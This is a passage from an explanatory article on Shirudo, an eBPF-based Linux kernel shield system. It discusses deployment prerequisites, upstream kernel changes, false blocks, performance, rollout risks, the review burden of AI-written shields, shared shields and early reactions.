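|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | In front of the application, often on another machine | At a hook in the running kernel | In place of the faulty kernel function | In the installed software |
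| Information available | The request, if the firewall can decrypt and decode it | The operation, the program that asked for it and some kernel data | Everything the faulty function can use | Everything the software can use |
| Restart | No | No | Not to install it, but the kernel still needs regular updates and reboots | Yes, of the program or, for a kernel patch, usually the whole machine |
| Preparation | Route the relevant traffic through a firewall | Install a modified kernel on a machine with a TPM, and set up signing keys | Run a kernel build that the provider supports | Test the update and schedule the restart |
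| Typical failure | The attacker rewrites the input or finds another route | The shield blocks legitimate work, or the kernel has no suitable hook | The provider releases no live patch for the flaw, or releases it late | The machine stays exposed until the restart, or the update breaks something |

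## What does an operator need to run Shirudo, and what can go wrong?

To run Shirudo in production, an operator needs machines with a TPM 2.0 chip and a Linux kernel that includes Shirudo's patches, as Zorz reports. Switching to that kernel requires a reboot. Shields can then be installed without another reboot, but only on machines that the operator prepared before the attack.

### What to set up

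Most recent servers have a TPM 2.0 chip or a socket for one. Many small embedded devices don't, although Linuxiac lists them among the systems Shirudo is intended for. Customers who rent virtual machines often get a virtual TPM, which the cloud provider runs in software. They would have to check whether Shirudo works with it, and the virtual TPM's record would be only as trustworthy as the provider.

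The modified kernel takes more work. Someone has to apply the patches, build the kernel and test it with the operator's hardware and applications. If the machines use Secure Boot, the operator also has to sign the kernel and configure the machines to trust the signature.

The operator then needs a key pair for signing upatches, and a startup process that gives the public key to the kernel at each boot. The operator can store the upatches in a container registry or in online storage such as Amazon's S3. Fastabend and his co-authors describe how shields report their counts to a collector outside the machine. A small Lua script converts the data from each upatch into OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data, so many companies could use a collector they already have.

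The test environment may take the most effort. It needs the same kernel builds and applications as the production machines, with realistic traffic, and it has to be somewhere a crash is acceptable. Isovalent's training lab is an easier place to start, and Bisi found it useful for learning the workflow, but it can't show how a shield will affect an operator's own applications.

Cruzado (2026), in *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo for Linux Security*, advises IT teams to check compatibility before choosing a machine, even for a trial. This is sensible because Fastabend and his co-authors want operators to treat eBPF security as part of the trusted computing base, the software that the whole system's security depends on. A bug in that software can do as much harm as a bug in the kernel, and Shirudo is still pre-release code.

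### Which kernel changes are upstream

The patches are necessary because Shirudo uses kernel features that are very new or don't exist yet. In their October slides, Fastabend and his co-authors separated "recent kernel additions" from the work still to do:

| Change | Purpose | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reworked signed loader, with ML-DSA signatures | Lets the kernel check who signed an eBPF program | Recent addition |
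| Keyring for eBPF keys | Holds the operator's keys and accepts no others after startup | Recent addition |
| Network sockets inside the kernel | Let eBPF programs send status reports and alerts | Recent addition |
| Labels in the eBPF file system, and on new files from the moment they appear | Protect shields and their data from root | Recent addition |
| Labels on open files and control groups (sets of processes) | Extend the protection to more kinds of object | Incomplete |
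| Signed attachment, pinning and removal | Brings a shield's whole life under the signature | To do |
| Signed loading of every eBPF program type | Allows more kinds of upatch | To do |
| More functions open to fmod_ret | Allows more precise mitigations | To do |

Operators may not yet be able to install a kernel that includes a "recent addition". Kernel maintainers collect new features in separate branches before merging them into mainline, and distributions pick them up later. Production use in November still required Shirudo's own patches, so standard kernels evidently lacked at least part of what Shirudo needs.

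The developers are well placed to get the rest accepted because Borkmann helps maintain the kernel's BPF code, but acceptance isn't guaranteed. Microsoft proposed another system for signing eBPF programs, called Hornet, and the BPF maintainer Alexei Starovoitov rejected it. Opening many more functions to fmod_ret may also meet resistance, since it would weaken the guarantee that those functions can fail safely.

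### Too late to start during an attack

Suppose an operator has only just heard of Shirudo when a kernel flaw and a working exploit become public. MoveTheNeedle.news points out that the operator would first have to check whether the exposed machines could run it. The operator would then have to install the modified kernel, set up the keys and registry, and reboot every machine. If a corrected kernel already exists, the operator could install that with the same reboot and would not need a shield.

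Someone in this position has quicker options. Cloudflare's shield for CopyFail and atgreen's block-copyfail were ordinary BPF LSM programs, which need none of Shirudo's patches if the kernel has BPF LSM enabled. An intruder with root access could remove them more easily than a Shirudo shield, but for a few days that may matter less than stopping the exploit.

The companies that can prepare now are mainly those that already build their own kernels. Cloudflare builds a new kernel about every week and could add Shirudo's patches to that process. Cisco can do the same for its own devices. Even these companies would have to reapply the patches to each new kernel and fix any conflicts. If that work delayed every kernel update by two days, Shirudo would lengthen the patch gap it is meant to cover.

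Most other companies run a kernel from Red Hat, Canonical, SUSE or another distribution. If they switched to their own, they would usually lose the distribution's kernel support. They could also lose live patching, since Canonical's service, for example, covers only Canonical's kernels. Most of these companies would be worse off if they gave up tested live patches for experimental shields, so they will probably wait until the distributions adopt the changes. That could take years, because enterprise distributions often keep the same kernel series that long. Customers of managed cloud services can't choose the kernel, so they depend on the provider to make the changes.

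Shirudo's developers, Fastabend and his co-authors, will need the Linux distributions, but they call two of the distributions' habits "broken". The first is building kernels with every possible feature switched on. This is convenient because one kernel suits everybody, but it gives attackers a lot of code that a typical server doesn't use. The second is shipping kernels that differ from the upstream stable versions, which makes fixes harder to transfer. Both complaints are reasonable, though for now a Shirudo kernel also differs from the stable versions.

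### Blocked work and missed attacks

Goodtech's *OpenAI et Cisco lancent Shirudo* calls it reasonable to worry that AI-written rules in the kernel could introduce bugs or block legitimate applications. The main safeguard is to watch what a shield would block before enforcing it, but this helps less on a small fleet or when an exploit is already public.

Cisco was more confident in an account of its earlier eBPF shields, which it described as so specific that false alarms should be extremely rare. Its example was a rule that stops a particular process from accessing a particular file it should never need. Cisco can make such a rule for its network switches because it chooses the software that runs on them and knows what each process needs. An operator of general-purpose servers usually knows much less about other people's applications, so the claim doesn't apply to those servers.

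When a shield blocks something by mistake, the cause may be hard to find. A backup program might fail with "Operation not permitted", and its engineer would probably first check the file permissions and SELinux rules, which wouldn't explain the error. Operators should therefore let application teams, as well as the security team, see the list of active shields and the counts of blocked requests. Someone with the authority to remove a shield also has to be available at night.

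A shield that misses a variant of the attack is harder to notice, because nothing breaks. Testing with several different exploits reduces the risk. An operator can also load a detector close to the faulty code and a mitigation earlier in the code path. If the detector reports an attack while the mitigation is active, the attacker must have bypassed the mitigation. This would suit flaws such as CopyFail, where eBPF can observe the fault itself but can only block an earlier step. The detector doesn't help if it misses the same variant, so the detector and mitigation should come from separate analyses of the flaw.

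### How much a shield slows a machine

The slowdown depends mostly on how often the kernel reaches the hook. Suppose a shield's check takes 100 nanoseconds. If programs bind 100 sockets a second, the check uses 10 microseconds of processor time each second, too little to notice. At a hook that handles a million network packets a second, the same check uses a tenth of a second, or 10% of one processor core.

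Cisco said its earlier shields had a negligible effect on performance and demonstrated one on a running switch, where processor load, memory and latency stayed the same. That is plausible for a single rule about file access. The earlier research system PET is a better guide to the worst case, with a slowdown of about 10% under a full load of protections. Operators can limit the slowdown by measuring each shield under a normal load and removing it after the real patch arrives.

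### A faulty shield on every machine

The best-known example of a bad security update came from CrowdStrike, whose software watches for attacks on company computers. On 19 July 2024, it sent a faulty file of detection data to Windows machines. CrowdStrike's code in the Windows kernel used the file to look up a value that didn't exist, read past the end of a list and crashed the machine. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected about 8.5 million machines by then. Many of them crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

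The eBPF verifier would probably catch this exact mistake in a shield, but it would accept a shield that refused every network connection, which would be much the same as a crash for the people who depend on the machine.

Such a shield could also be difficult to remove. The target has to fetch the delete entry itself, which it can't do without network connections. Restarting might not help either, because Shirudo reapplies all its upatches during startup. A local administrator couldn't delete the shield, since the design prevents even root from doing that. The operator might have to start the machine from another disk or with a kernel that doesn't load Shirudo. Anyone planning to use Shirudo should practise this recovery on a test machine first.

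As a precaution, a shield could return to monitoring mode if the target loses contact with the registry for, say, an hour. This would restore the connection if a faulty network shield had blocked it, but it would also let attackers switch shields off by blocking the connection and waiting. A better rule might be to exempt Shirudo's own connections from every network shield and test that exemption each time.

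Releasing shields in stages would prevent most large accidents. In a fleet of 10,000 targets that each check for updates every ten minutes, at evenly spread times, a new shield would reach 1,000 targets per minute. If the operator needed seven minutes to notice a fault and publish the delete entry, 7,000 targets would already have the faulty shield. If the operator first released the shield to 100 targets and waited an hour before continuing, the fault would affect only those 100.

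If the whole fleet runs the same kernel build, a selector based on the build would not separate a test group from the rest, so an operator might need a second update list for the test group. Waiting an hour to update the other 9,900 machines also leaves them exposed for longer. The wait is usually worthwhile, except perhaps when attackers are already breaking in.

### When the temporary shield stays

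An operator who has blocked the only known exploit may feel less pressure to install the real patch. Bisi stresses that Shirudo doesn't replace patching, but temporary measures often stay in place, especially when removing them takes effort and leaving them seems harmless.

At the autumn rate of about 33 kernel CVEs a day, an operator who skips one four-week reboot cycle misses roughly 920 fixes. If 10% of them concern code that the machine uses, as Kroah-Hartman estimates for a normal system, the machine still has about 90 relevant flaws, and the shield covers one of them.

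If a shield's selector specifies the build ID of the vulnerable kernel, the shield no longer applies after the machine starts a corrected one. Shields at security checkpoints often work on many builds, so they may remain active until someone adds a delete entry. An operator could assign each of these shields a review date and a responsible person. An alarm on that date would be safer than automatic removal, which could reopen the flaw if the patch was late.

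Shirudo doesn't force anyone to reboot. In comments reported by Goodtech, Graf calls update cycles of several months "no longer acceptable". Using shields to justify such a cycle would defeat Shirudo's purpose, but no technical safeguard can stop a company from doing it. Managers would have to set a deadline for the real patch and keep to it even when a shield is in place.

### Too much code for one reviewer

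AI agents can write shields faster than people can read them. MoveTheNeedle.news says the time saved depends on how quickly human teams can check and approve the result. The 489 serious flaws in the developers' experiment came from a four-month period, or about four a day. At that rate, a reviewer who needed two hours for each shield would have to work eight hours a day, including weekends. An operator with several kernel builds might also have to check several versions of some shields.

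The companies emphasise human approval more than any other safeguard, but it does little if the reviewer is too busy to read the code. After approving fifty harmless shields, a tired reviewer may well approve the next one without noticing that it blocks too much. That shield would still have a valid signature, and the TPM would still record that the machine had loaded it.

The most effective remedy is to need fewer shields. If an operator considers them only for flaws that affect its own machines and that attackers can realistically use, the number may fall to at most a few a month, which a person can review properly.

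Operators can also remove features they don't use. Fastabend and his co-authors put "massive hardening" first in their list of what Linux needs, ahead of faster mitigations. If a server has no Bluetooth code, nobody has to write, review, test or eventually remove a shield for a Bluetooth flaw. Removing features takes some knowledge of the machine, but unlike Shirudo, it works on the kernels companies already have.

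### Shared shields

Cisco and OpenAI hope to eventually publish tested shields alongside vulnerability disclosures, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. Operators running the same software could then start from a common shield and test it with their own traffic.

This could help smaller companies a lot, because many of them have nobody who could write a shield or evaluate one written by an AI agent. The person who found the flaw could test the shield with the original exploit. If hundreds of operators then ran it in monitoring mode and reported what it would have blocked, they would find more side effects than any of them could alone.

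Publishing a shield also helps attackers. Suppose a detector runs at the start of a certain kernel function and reports any message longer than 64 bytes. An attacker who reads the detector's code learns which function is faulty and how to trigger the fault. Distributing only the compiled bytecode would not hide much, since AI agents and ordinary tools can analyse that too.

How much this matters depends on whether the shield or the fix is published first. Once a fix is public, attackers can learn the same things from it, so the shield adds little. If the shield appears first, it may give them their first good clue. Companies that don't run Shirudo, which at present means almost all of them, would then face better-informed attackers and get nothing in return. Until Shirudo is common, it would be safer to publish most shields no earlier than the fix. An exception would make sense for flaws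 that are already widely exploited, because attackers have little left to learn about them.

A broad shield reveals less about a vulnerability than a precise one. An attacker who reads a shield that refuses all AF_ALG sockets learns only which part of the kernel to search. Even that may be enough for an attacker with a good AI model, since a Calif researcher using AI found Java4Shell in an hour. Sharing shields privately before disclosure would limit who can read them, but news of Java4Shell leaked during its embargo, and a larger group would find it harder to keep a secret.

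Operators would still have to decide whose signature to trust. They could build a shared shield from its source code, test it and sign it with their own key, which is safer but takes time. Or they could add a publisher's key to their keyrings and accept its shields, which would be faster. But anyone who stole that key could sign shields that all these operators' systems would accept, and a mistake by the publisher could spread as widely as CrowdStrike's did.

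The companies that can run Shirudo today mostly build their own kernels, so a shared shield with a detector made for an exact position in Ubuntu's kernel would probably not work on theirs. Shields at security checkpoints would transfer more easily.

### Early reactions

The trade press has been interested but cautious. LeMagIT's *Shirudo : le « bouclier » IA pour Linux d'OpenAI et Cisco* (2026) says the shield is still far from stopping every attack, and describes shields as stopgaps that have yet to be tested in real-world use. This is fair, since the published results come from the developers' own tests. Kovacs, in SecurityWeek, also considers the tool not yet ready for production.

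Goodtech reports that a defence similar to the one in the launch demonstration also worked against a recent PHP vulnerability, which suggests that Shirudo's protection for applications isn't limited to Java.

Bisi, a practitioner, sees Shirudo as a promising direction. Bisi had not yet used it in a real environment but planned to examine it more closely with colleagues before the end of the year. Bisi expects the pull-based delivery to fit well into controlled infrastructure if operators carefully design the process around it.

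Kernel developers don't all accept the project's premise. Fastabend and his co-authors argue that simply rolling out new kernel releases across a fleet is "not feasible anymore". Kroah-Hartman recommends doing just that and cites Android as proof that it can work at very large scale. Both can be right about different operators. A phone's owner can restart it overnight, while a company with one old database server may have to negotiate for weeks over an hour of downtime.

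The developers had already conceded some of the critics' points in their October slides. Isovalent has announced an online session where its experts and OpenAI's will discuss the project's background, design and future. Operators could use it to ask when Shirudo will run on a standard kernel, and how to recover a machine that a faulty shield has cut off from the network.
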